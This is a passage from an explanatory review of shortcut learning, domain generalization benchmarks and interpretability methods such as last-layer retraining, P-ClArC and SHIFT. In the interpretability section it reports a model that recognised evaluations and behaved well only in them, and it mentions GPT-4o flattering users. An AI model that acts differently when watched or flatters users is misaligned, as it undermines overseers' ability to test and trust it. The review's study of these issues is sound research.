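| Mixup | blends of examples from two environments | 67.1% | 63.6% | 69.0% |
| MLDG | practice at transferring between environments | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| CORAL | features with the same mean and covariance everywhere | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | features with similar distributions everywhere | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |
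| DANN | features that hide the environment from a second network | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| C-DANN | the same as DANN, separately for each label | 66.1% | 61.1% | 68.7% |

No other method beat ordinary training by a full point under any model-selection rule. On four datasets, ordinary training also beat the best published results that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found, for example scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on PACS. They suspect that the larger network, data augmentation and careful tuning explain its strength. Earlier papers therefore probably credited new training objectives with gains that a better baseline would have matched. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that some of the other methods might also improve with more work.

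### How choosing a model can use test information

The third rule breaks the terms of the problem, since a developer who is preparing for an unknown environment has no labelled examples from it. Coloured MNIST shows how much the rule matters. With selection on the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. With selection on the test environment, IRM rose to 70.2% and ordinary training to 58.5%. (These scores average over all choices of the hidden environment, so they are not comparable with the earlier 66.9% for IRM.)

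Suppose some of the 20 networks follow colour and the others follow the digit. Colour predicts the label better in the two original training environments, so selection on training data picks a colour network, which then fails in the test environment, whereas selection on test data picks a digit network. Choosing one of 20 networks conveys at most log₂ 20 (about 4.3) bits of information about the test environment, but one bit is enough to decide between colour and the digit. Choosing settings on test data has then ruled out reliance on colour, which was the purpose of the invariance penalty.

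IRM's small lead in the last column of the table comes entirely from this dataset. On the other six, it scored an average of 1.8 points lower than ordinary training, even when settings were chosen using the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors specify how to choose its settings, and that any choice rests on an assumption about the new environment that nobody can test in advance.

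A limitation of DomainBed that matters more for shortcuts is that, in every dataset except Coloured MNIST, a new environment changes how the pictures look but probably not which label is correct. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, argue that this is why ordinary training is so hard to beat on the standard benchmarks. If one classifier is the best possible in every environment, training on all the data pooled together is a sound way to find it.

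They also prove that pooling falls short when the best classifier differs between environments. For example, suppose two equally large groups label the same kind of sentence, and 90% of the first group but 20% of the second call it offensive. The pooled rate is 55%, so a pooled classifier predicts "offensive" and is wrong 45% of the time. A classifier that is given the labeller's group is wrong 15% of the time. The remedy is to give the model information about the environment, which is the opposite of what invariance methods do.

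### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

The DomainBed result has held up well on the kinds of data it covered. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which ERM++, a more carefully tuned version of ordinary training, beat all recent specialised methods on DomainBed. In *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026), ordinary training beat a newer method on each of PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and Terra Incognita. The average lead was 1.6 points, which was not statistically significant with so few datasets.

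The pattern also holds for motion-sensor data. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no alternative objective significantly beat ordinary training in either of two test settings, and several did significantly worse in one of them. ERM++ came closest, with a gain of 0.8 points that could have been chance.

A larger study found less uniform results. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods and chose all settings using the training environments. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the target environment itself.

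| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in new kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% (MBCD) | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% (MOOSA) | 92.8% |
| Motor faults (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% (MOOSA) | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.6% (MOOSA) | 75.2% |

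Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which fits the sentiment task but hardly fits the eight-point gain on motor faults. They also stress that no method is best on every task. Picking the best method for each task after seeing the test results also uses test information that a developer wouldn't have. A developer who chose MBCD because it did well on the kitchen data would have done slightly worse than ordinary training on motor faults. But MOOSA beat ordinary training on all four tasks, by 1.0 to 8.3 points, so the claim that nothing beats ordinary training is too strong for this kind of data.

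MOOSA's advantage is weak support for invariance because its additional training tasks, which include predicting one kind of signal from another, do not reward features for being the same across environments. JAT, which does reward this, gained between 0.5 and 3.2 points.

The same study gives good evidence that data matter. In the kitchen task, ordinary training averaged 51.3% with data from one kitchen and 59.8% with data from two. That gain of 8.5 points is larger than the 5.1 points that the best method added, although the second kitchen also provided more examples. Dong and colleagues also tested CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned web images, without training it further on the task. The largest version scored 91.1% on the actions of humans, animals and cartoon figures, 20 points above the best specialised method, but only 33.0% in the kitchens. Broad training data help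 with a new visual style, which the web probably covers well, but they do not replace examples of an unusual task.

### Last-layer retraining

More data is also the remedy in last-layer retraining, but here the amount is small and the choice of examples is deliberate. Kirichenko and colleagues call the method deep feature reweighting. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on all the training data in the ordinary way, without group labels.
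2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest, so that the network turns each input into a fixed list of features.
3. Take a separate set of examples with group labels. Keep every example from the smallest group and a random sample of the same size from each of the others.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the features of these balanced examples, with a penalty on the total size of the weights that pushes many of them to zero.
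5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random samples, average the weights, and use the result as the new last layer.

In the balanced set, the shortcut no longer predicts the label, so the regression tends to give it little weight. It also matters that this set is separate from the original training data, because refitting the last layer on examples from that data worked considerably less well. The only setting to tune is the strength of the penalty. The table compares the results with those of ordinary training and Group DRO. CivilComments is a collection of online comments in which the mention of a group, such as a religion, is a shortcut for the label "toxic".

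| Dataset | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, last-layer retraining | Worst group, Group DRO | Average, ordinary training | Average, last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

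Last-layer retraining roughly matches Group DRO while needing group labels for only a small, separate set of examples. It lowers average accuracy by up to five points.

A new last layer can only recombine features the network already computes, so these results imply that the networks had learned the core features in ordinary training but given them too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this more directly. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time, and tested them on the usual images and on birds against plain grey.

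| Training images | Worst group, usual images | Worst group, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches 100% of the time | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any birds on the wrong background recognised the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. These networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have been able to recognise birds before they were trained on Waterbirds.

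Kirichenko and colleagues also trained small networks on "dominoes", images with a 0 or a 1 on top as the shortcut and a harder picture below as the core feature. When the shortcut matched the label 95% or 99% of the time, a regression trained on balanced examples could recover the core feature from the network's activations almost as well as a network trained on the core feature alone. When the shortcut always matched, the networks got every example in the worst group wrong. The regression still recovered the core feature when the lower picture showed digits or clothes, but did much worse when it showed cars and trucks. Ordinary training can fail to learn a difficult core feature properly if an easy shortcut makes it unnecessary.

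Retraining only the last layer also has a limit on ordinary photographs. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and the network in this study followed shape in only 21% of such cases. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share to 34%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%. Much of the preference for texture therefore lay in the earlier layers, or at least a new last layer could not undo it.

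### Causal features on tabular data

The invariance argument also implies that a model restricted to the causes of an outcome should transfer better than one that uses everything, regardless of how a network learns its features. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested this on 16 tasks about health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The data are tables with easily understood columns, such as age or income, so the researchers could use existing research to sort them by causal role.

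In the diabetes task, for instance, education and former smoking count as causal. Obesity is only "arguably causal", because diabetes and its treatment also affect weight. High blood pressure is anti-causal, meaning it is an effect of diabetes. The environments are different racial groups. For each task, Nastl and Hardt trained many kinds of model on each set of features and chose among them by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.

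Models with all the features had the highest accuracy both in-distribution and out-of-distribution on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Their accuracy did not drop more in new environments than that of models with only causal features, and on seven tasks it dropped significantly less. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all five tasks that had them. IRM and four related methods did no better than standard models with the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction identified causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers applied it.

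The small size of the causal sets is part of the explanation. The task of predicting deaths in hospital had 7,491 features, of which Nastl and Hardt classed only five as clearly causal, and on seven of the 16 tasks the causal models did little more than predict the most common label. The arguably causal sets were much larger, but models using them still did not perform best. Nastl and Hardt suggest another reason: if a new environment contains the same kinds of people in different proportions, and each kind has the same chance of the outcome as before, then the best predictor in one environment is also the best in the other.

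Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that these datasets do not test the causal argument. They examined three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. For many of the features labelled causal, the relation to the outcome changed considerably between environments, while for many of the other features it was stable. A true and complete set of causes should show the opposite pattern, so either the labels were wrong or the datasets omitted some causes.

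They also simulated data of the form

y = a·x + s·b·r + noise

where x is the cause, r stands for the non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. With s still at 1 in the test data, the model with all features won. With s at −1, the model with only x won. The crossover is easy to work out when x and r are independent. The full model expects the second term to be b·r, so its additional squared error is proportional to (1 − s)². The causal model leaves the term out, and its additional squared error is proportional to s². The causal model therefore wins only when s falls below one half, which means that the non-causal relation has to lose more than half its strength before it is better to ignore it.

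Nastl and Hardt accept the theory and say their results challenge only how often its assumptions hold. The two papers are compatible on that reading. Using every feature is the better default for tables like these, but not for the pneumonia detector, because its most useful shortcut stopped working altogether in Indiana.

### The case against mechanistic interpretability

The results so far count against special objectives, but not against looking inside the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make the general case against looking inside in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through its individual neurons and the circuits they form. Hendrycks and Hiscott compare it to predicting the weather by following every molecule. They argue that a network is a complex system whose behaviour arises from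 a huge number of weak interactions, so researchers should study it at a higher level.

They also argue that advanced models are too large to explain briefly. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, but a person can work only with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph. Any explanation that short must leave out the unusual cases, which are often where a system becomes dangerous. This objection applies to distribution shift because an explanation that fits common inputs may be wrong for later inputs.

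Their third argument is that interpretability research has a poor record. Researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but on another dataset it responded to different kinds. A team at Google DeepMind spent months locating the components that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and those components explained less of the model's performance after a slight change of format. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. DeepMind's interpretability team reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up on complete reverse-engineering, and that its prediction that sparse-autoencoder probes would perform better out of distribution had largely proved false.

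Potts (2025) gives the most thorough reply in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still work to understand, because networks are deterministic systems that people built and can examine completely. Potts also disputes the claim that interpretability research has not improved models. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to find a better one, and later studies of how language and image models work led to improved designs.

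On safety, Potts largely agrees with the critics. The gains so far seem to have come mostly from behavioural tests, changes to training and sound software design. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users too much in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it through training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used an analysis of the model's internals. If Potts had to judge a model's risks, he would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term, but would also invest in interpretability because behavioural tests will eventually fail as situations become more adversarial.

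The DeepMind team describes a case where behavioural tests failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented being evaluated. When they subtracted it, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They needed only a partial understanding of the model to do this.

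That case also shows a limit of the critics' argument. Researchers may still be able to find the one direction that represents gender or a water background, even though they cannot summarise a whole network in a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend representation engineering, a mechanism-level method that reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. They object to explaining networks from the smallest parts upwards, which leaves open whether removing one known shortcut from inside a network can work.

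### Where there are no disambiguating examples

The strongest results for better data all depend on disambiguating examples. The harder version of Bias in Bios has none, so the balanced set for last-layer retraining would be empty. Group DRO would also fail, because it cannot reduce the loss of a group that has no examples.

Just Train Twice does not use group labels in training. It trains one network, finds the examples that are hard for it, and gives them more weight when training a second. It reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. But its designers used group labels to tune its settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues note that virtually all methods in this literature do the same. The approach also relies on the first network getting the disambiguating examples wrong, so it cannot help if there are none.

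An advocate of better data can answer that developers should collect it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons is to label a small set of them, and later comparisons show that last-layer retraining works well even with very few minority examples. This answer is convincing when the developer knows which feature to vary and can find or make the examples, but it does not help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed or with conditions that do not exist yet.

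Even a network that has learned the core feature needs this outside knowledge. In the version of Waterbirds without disambiguating images, the network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, even though it could recognise the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues could show this ability only because they already knew the background was the shortcut and could paint it grey.

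## The view that the shortcut should be found and removed inside the model

The main argument for working inside the model starts from data without disambiguating examples, such as the harder version of Bias in Bios. One possible classifier there follows profession and another follows gender. Let c(x) be the label that the core feature indicates for a biography x, s(x) the label that the shortcut indicates, and y the label in the data. Then

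c(x) = s(x) = y for every training example

The two classifiers give the same output on every training example. They therefore have the same average loss, the same loss in each group and environment, and the same IRM penalties, because all of these depend only on outputs and labels.

Inside the network, the two rules can look different. If one pattern of activations responds to "she" and another to words about nursing, a person who knows the purpose of the classifier can tell which pattern belongs to the task. Marks and colleagues argue that the problem with a shortcut is that nobody intended the model to use it, however well it predicts the label. They expect two rules to fit the training data equally well when the classes come from different sources, and cite the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues. They also mention a concern about language models trained on human ratings. If reviewers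 approve all the desirable answers in training and no others, the ratings fit "give desirable answers" and "give answers that reviewers approve" equally well.

This argument requires the network to represent the two features separately and a person to recognise them. Training a network from scratch on male professors and female nurses would do little to separate gender from profession. But Marks and colleagues used Pythia-70M, a small language model that had already been trained on a large collection of general text, where some nurses are men and many professors are women. The information that separates the features therefore still comes from data, in this case unlabelled text that other people collected for another purpose. The person uses their knowledge of the task in place of the missing labels.

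A person can supply that knowledge by marking regions of the input, labeling examples that contain the shortcut, or judging the features that the network already uses.

### Penalties on irrelevant regions

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, let a person mark the parts of each input that should not affect the prediction. Training then minimises

Σₙ loss(n) + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

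The first term is the ordinary loss, summed over the examples n, and the last is a common penalty on large weights θ. The middle term is new. In it, xₙⱼ is the value of pixel j in image n, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. The derivative measures how much the log-probabilities would change if the pixel changed slightly. Aₙⱼ is 1 where the person has marked the pixel as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere, so the term penalizes only sensitivity to marked pixels.

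One experiment by Ross and colleagues reproduces the ambiguous case with images of 5 by 5 coloured pixels in two classes. In the first class, the four corners have the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. In the second class, neither is true. Either rule classifies every image correctly, but networks trained in the ordinary way learned the corner rule every time. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, the network learned the other rule from the same images and labels. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

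They also built Decoy MNIST, which adds a small grey square to a random corner of each handwritten digit. The square's shade reveals the digit in training but is random in the test. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training but only 55% in the test, while the same kind of network scored 96% in the test on normal digits. Marking the squares as irrelevant restored test accuracy to the level for normal digits.

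Held-out data with the same decoy would be a poor basis for choosing the penalty weight λ₁, for the reasons Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about the same size. They also tried a version in which nobody marks pixels in advance. They trained one network, marked the pixels that network was most sensitive to, trained a second network with those pixels penalised, and so on. An expert then chooses among the resulting networks. On Decoy MNIST, the second network matched the accuracy on normal digits, but by the last round some networks had returned to using the squares.

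This penalty falls between behavioural and mechanism-level methods. Calculating the derivative requires the network's weights, but the derivative describes only how the output responds to the input, not the steps in between. The method also requires the shortcut to be confined to a specific part of the input. In the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, most regions carried some sign of the hospital, so marking all of them would have covered the lungs too.

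### Whether a better saliency map means better generalization

A saliency map shows which pixels most influence a network's output. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found evidence against an assumption they began with. They had assumed that a network uses a shortcut if its map highlights an irrelevant area, such as a patient's shoulder when the task is to find pneumonia, and that moving the highlights to the relevant area, in this case the lungs, would remove the shortcut.

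They compared ordinary training with five methods that use a mask of the relevant region during training. For each network, they measured the AUC on shifted data and the overlap between the saliency map and the mask. The overlap is the area both cover divided by the area at least one covers, so 1 is a perfect match.

The assumption held on artificial images. The task was to tell one cross from two. A small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the right answer in training but the wrong one in the test. The ordinary network had an AUC of 0, meaning it ranked every pair of test images the wrong way round. Across the trained networks, those with better overlap tended to have a better AUC.

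They then created two shifts with real X-rays. In the first, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the ill patients in the training set came from one of two image collections. In the second, the task was to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the ill patients had been X-rayed from the same side (front or back). The test sets reversed these links. The mask for the heart task was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, and the masks for pneumonia were boxes around the diseased areas.

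| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffle the pixels outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff: make activations similar with and without shuffling | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial: hide from a second network whether the image was shuffled | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
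| GradMask: penalise the gradient of the difference between the class scores | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Several of these methods improved generalization, but overlap did not reliably predict which ones. On pneumonia, ActDiff had the best AUC with slightly worse overlap than ordinary training, while GradMask had the best overlap but did no better than guessing. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures, but shuffling the pixels gave the highest AUC without improving overlap. The penalty of Ross and colleagues, which worked well on Decoy MNIST, did not help on either task.

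The masks could also hurt performance. When Viviano and colleagues removed the link between the disease and the source or view of the image, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 on the heart task and 0.76 on pneumonia, while ActDiff reached only 0.63 and 0.60.

The likely reason is that a saliency map shows where the network is sensitive but not which property it detects there. If two X-ray machines differ in contrast, the difference also appears inside the lungs, and a network can learn to detect it there even when the mask excludes everything else. Viviano and colleagues note that their methods don't address shortcuts inside the mask. They also caution that they used small datasets and severe shifts, so their results don't rule out a stronger relationship elsewhere. Still, developers should not treat a sensible saliency map on a medical image as evidence that the model will work at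 another hospital.

### Removing a direction from the activations

A shortcut with no fixed location, such as brightness, can still correspond to a direction in the activations. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, used this in projective class artifact compensation, or P-ClArC. ("Clever Hans" was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.) At a chosen layer, the method replaces the activation a with

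h(a) = a − (v·a)v + (v·z)v

Here v is the shortcut's direction, scaled to length 1, v·a is how far the activation a lies along it, and z is the average activation of examples without the shortcut. The formula replaces the activation's position along v with that of z. For example, if v = (0, 1), a = (3, 5) and z = (2, 1), the result is (3, 1). The later layers then receive the same value along v for every input, so they cannot use it to tell inputs apart. The method requires no retraining.

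The projection assumes that the network represents everything else in directions perpendicular to v, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. Suppose the core feature's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with v, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. A movement of length 1 along the core feature then has a component of 0.6 along v, which the projection removes, and a component of 0.8 perpendicular to v, which it keeps. The damage can be large. In one test in *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023), the projection lowered accuracy on ordinary CelebA images from 93.7% to 56.6%.

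Finding v is also harder than it seems. Anders and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell activations with the shortcut from those without it, and used its weights as the direction. But the weights that separate two sets best need not point from one set to the other. Suppose a layer has two activations:

- a₁ = t + n
- a₂ = n

where t is 1 if the shortcut is present and 0 if not, and n is noise from other parts of the image. The shortcut changes only a₁, so its true direction is (1, 0). But the best classifier subtracts a₂ from a₁ to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away.

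Dreyer and colleagues instead calculate how each activation varies together with the shortcut label:

v ∝ Σₓ (a(x) − ā)(t(x) − t̄)

The bars stand for averages over the examples. In the small example, with unlimited data, this gives exactly (1, 0). To test it on real networks, they added artificial shortcuts to images and measured how the activations changed. Their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the average change, while those from linear classifiers and similar regressions stayed below 0.6. Directions that matched the change more closely also led to better corrections.

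The same study introduced a second way to use the direction, called RR-ClArC (the letters RR stand for "right reason"). It leaves the activations alone and retrains the later layers with an additional penalty:

L = ordinary loss + λ · (∇ₐ f(a) · v)²

f is the part of the network after the chosen layer, and ∇ₐ f(a) · v is the rate at which its output changes when the activation moves along v. This is the idea of Ross and colleagues applied to a direction inside the network instead of a region of the image. The earlier layers have to stay fixed, because otherwise the shortcut could move to a different direction while v stayed the same. The penalty covers only small movements around the training examples, so a low value does not guarantee that a large movement along v will have no effect.

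Unlike the projection (P-ClArC), the penalty (RR-ClArC) can apply to one class at a time. Dreyer and colleagues inserted a timestamp into many photographs of tench, a kind of fish. A timestamp should not count as evidence of a fish, but similar patterns are useful for recognising a digital clock. The projection removes the direction for every class, and it lowered accuracy on the classes that used related features. The penalty made only the "tench" output insensitive to the timestamp and left the other classes largely unaffected. It also matched or beat the projection on images with the shortcut in all 12 combinations of network and dataset that they tried.

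Unlike last-layer retraining and Group DRO, these methods don't need examples from every group. If some of the fish photographs have a timestamp and no other photographs do, the group "other object with timestamp" is empty, but the methods can still find the direction by comparing fish with and without a timestamp. As Delzer and Bender point out, though, at least one class has to include examples both with and without the shortcut. A comparison across classes would produce a direction that mixes the shortcut with the core feature. The harder version of Bias in Bios doesn't meet this condition, since it has no female professors or male nurses. Someone also has to know what the shortcut is to label examples of it.

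### Ablating features that a person judges irrelevant

The method of Marks and colleagues reverses this order. A person first sees which features the classifier uses and then decides which of them are shortcuts. The method is called SHIFT, short for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. An "autoencoder feature" here means one of the directions that a sparse autoencoder learns, and f is its strength. In the Bias in Bios experiment, the steps were as follows:

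1. Train a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Its inputs are activations from the next-to-last layer of Pythia-70M, averaged over the whole biography, and the classifier itself is a logistic regression.
2. Use sparse autoencoders at many points in the language model to express its activations as sums of autoencoder features. Estimate how much each one affects the classifier's loss, and keep those with a large effect. This left 67.
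3. Have a person judge each of these. The person reads the passages of general text in which the autoencoder feature is most active, and looks at the words whose predicted probability changes most when it is ablated.
4. Set the ones that the person considers irrelevant to profession to zero. There were 55 of them.
5. As an option, refit the logistic regression on the same biased biographies, with those 55 still set to zero.

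Step 2 uses a quantity called the indirect effect:

IE(f; x) = m(x | do(f = 0)) − m(x), where m(x) = −log C(y | x)

C(y | x) is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so m is the classifier's loss. do(f = 0) means running the model with f set to zero and recomputing everything that depends on f. A positive indirect effect means the loss rises when f is set to zero, so the classifier was using f to get the right answer.

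Calculating this exactly would take a separate run for each of the tens of thousands of autoencoder features at every point. A much cheaper estimate uses the slope of the loss:

IE(f; x) ≈ (∂m/∂f) · (0 − f)

If f is 2 and the slope is −0.3, for example, setting f to zero should raise the loss by about 0.6. A single backward pass gives the slopes for all autoencoder features. The estimate was too low for some early parts of the model, so Marks and colleagues used the slopes at ten points between f and zero instead of one.

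Step 3 adds information that the labels lack. In biographies, one autoencoder feature was active on words related to women and raised the probability of words such as "husband" and "née", so the researchers removed it. Another was active on "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), so they kept it. They used no additional biographies from the dataset, labelled or unlabelled.

They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The "gender" column shows how often the classifier's output matches the person's gender, so 50% means it no longer follows gender.

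| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept probe | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 autoencoder features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

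With retraining, SHIFT matched the overall accuracy of a classifier trained on balanced data and came within three points of its worst-group accuracy. The retraining used the same biased biographies as the original training. With the main gender features switched off, relying more on profession was apparently the easiest way to fit their labels. The classifier's output then had almost no relation to gender, but this doesn't show that gender information is gone from the activations.

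The comparison with neurons indicates that SHIFT depends heavily on the autoencoders. A person could not judge the neurons, so Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to select the 55 that contributed most to predicting gender. This gave the neuron-based version an unfair advantage, but it still did much worse than SHIFT. In a separate survey, people rated the interpretability of the most influential autoencoder features in this task at 81.5 out of 100, compared with 36.0 for the most influential neurons. The raters were machine learning researchers, so other people might find both harder to interpret.

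Human judgement also compared well with automatic selection. When the researchers used the balanced data to select the 55 autoencoder features, profession accuracy was the same as with SHIFT, but worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower. The automatic rule considered only a feature's connection with gender, so it could remove features that also helped to recognise a profession, whereas a person could consider both.

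The concept probe is a more serious competitor because it is so simple. The researchers chose 20 keywords related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation". They measured how similar each biography's activations were to those for each keyword, and trained a classifier on these 20 similarity scores alone. This did not require training an autoencoder or inspecting features, yet the probe closed about two thirds of the gap in profession accuracy between the original classifier and the one trained on balanced data. SHIFT without retraining closed about 86%. Much of the benefit in this experiment therefore came from a person stating what the task is about, which does not require examining the model's internals in detail.

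### The word-deletion critique

Critics repeated the experiment and found that simpler corrections also worked. They first found that ten of the 55 ablated autoencoder features were in the embedding layer, which turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers before the model processes any context. A feature there can represent little more than the presence of particular words. The critics also deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a new classifier on the remaining text.

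| Correction | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate all 55 autoencoder features (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Ablate only the 10 in the embedding layer | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Ablate only the other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |
| Delete gendered words, classifier on layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |
| Delete gendered words, classifier on layer 4 | 86.5% | not given |

Ten features tied to individual words thus produced most of SHIFT's improvement, and deleting the words themselves worked as well as SHIFT with retraining. The critics also trained a classifier on averaged embeddings from a different model, skipping the language processing. With the words deleted, this classifier was right 92.7% of the time on balanced data. They concluded that the test is too easy to show that sparse autoencoders are useful, because a tool that detected only specific words would also pass it. They did not conclude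 that SHIFT is a bad method.

The comparison with word deletion is less one-sided than the best figures suggest. At layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deletion reached 86.5%, below SHIFT both with and without retraining. Deletion's success depended on moving the classifier to layer 1. A developer with only the biased biographies would have struggled to discover that layer 1 was better, because accuracy on those biographies does not show whether a classifier relies on profession or gender.

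Deletion might also work less well on other tasks. Nurses and professors are easy to tell apart by their vocabulary, so a classifier can rely less on the remaining clues about gender. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of 28 occupations, deletion narrowed the gap between men and women but did not close it.

The main reply to the critique is that deleting gendered words requires knowing in advance that gender is the shortcut. Marks and colleagues present SHIFT as a method that does not require this knowledge, because a person judges whichever features the classifier uses. Someone who had never thought about gender would still see that most of the influential features responded to words such as "she" and "husband". The concept probe does not require knowledge of the shortcut either, but it requires a list of everything relevant and discards any useful evidence the list leaves out.

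This reply is sound in principle, but the experiment does not test it, because the people who judged the features had built the dataset around gender and knew what to look for. Under this reply, inspection would also be valuable on this dataset mainly for discovering the shortcut. Once a developer learns from the features that the classifier uses gender, they can address it with a behavioural method, either deleting the gendered words and retraining or collecting biographies of male nurses. Removal inside the model would have a clearer advantage with a shortcut that no list of words captures, such as a flattering tone.

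### Harder tests of shortcut removal

Later researchers turned the experiment into a standard test. SAEBench, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders published in 2025, includes a task called spurious correlation removal. It trains a classifier on data where two concepts always occur together, ablates the autoencoder features most closely connected with the unwanted one, and measures accuracy on data where the concepts are separate. The pairs include profession with gender, and the sentiment of a product review with the type of product. The score is

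100 × (accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a classifier trained on the right concept − accuracy before)

A score of 100 means ablation fully repaired the classifier, and 0 means it had no effect. An automatic rule chooses what to ablate, so the task tests whether the autoencoder isolates the shortcut but not whether a person could recognise it.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, used the task to evaluate a change to autoencoder training. They were concerned with feature absorption, in which a general feature stops responding to some cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may stop responding to short words because another feature covers short words that begin with S. This could weaken a correction like SHIFT, since ablating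 a general gender feature would miss the cases that more specific features absorbed.

Absorption happens because some words and properties often occur together in the training text. To break up these patterns, Narayanaswamy and colleagues replaced a random 30% of the words and word pieces with "..." while training the autoencoder. The table gives the removal scores for two language models. Each column is for autoencoders with a different average number of active features.

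| Language model and autoencoder training | 20 active | 40 active | 80 active | 160 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, ordinary | 19.8 | 25.8 | 20.1 | 8.4 |
| Pythia-160M, masked | 20.3 | 25.0 | 27.6 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ordinary | 22.8 | 23.0 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, masked | 21.2 | 30.1 | 30.7 | 32.8 |

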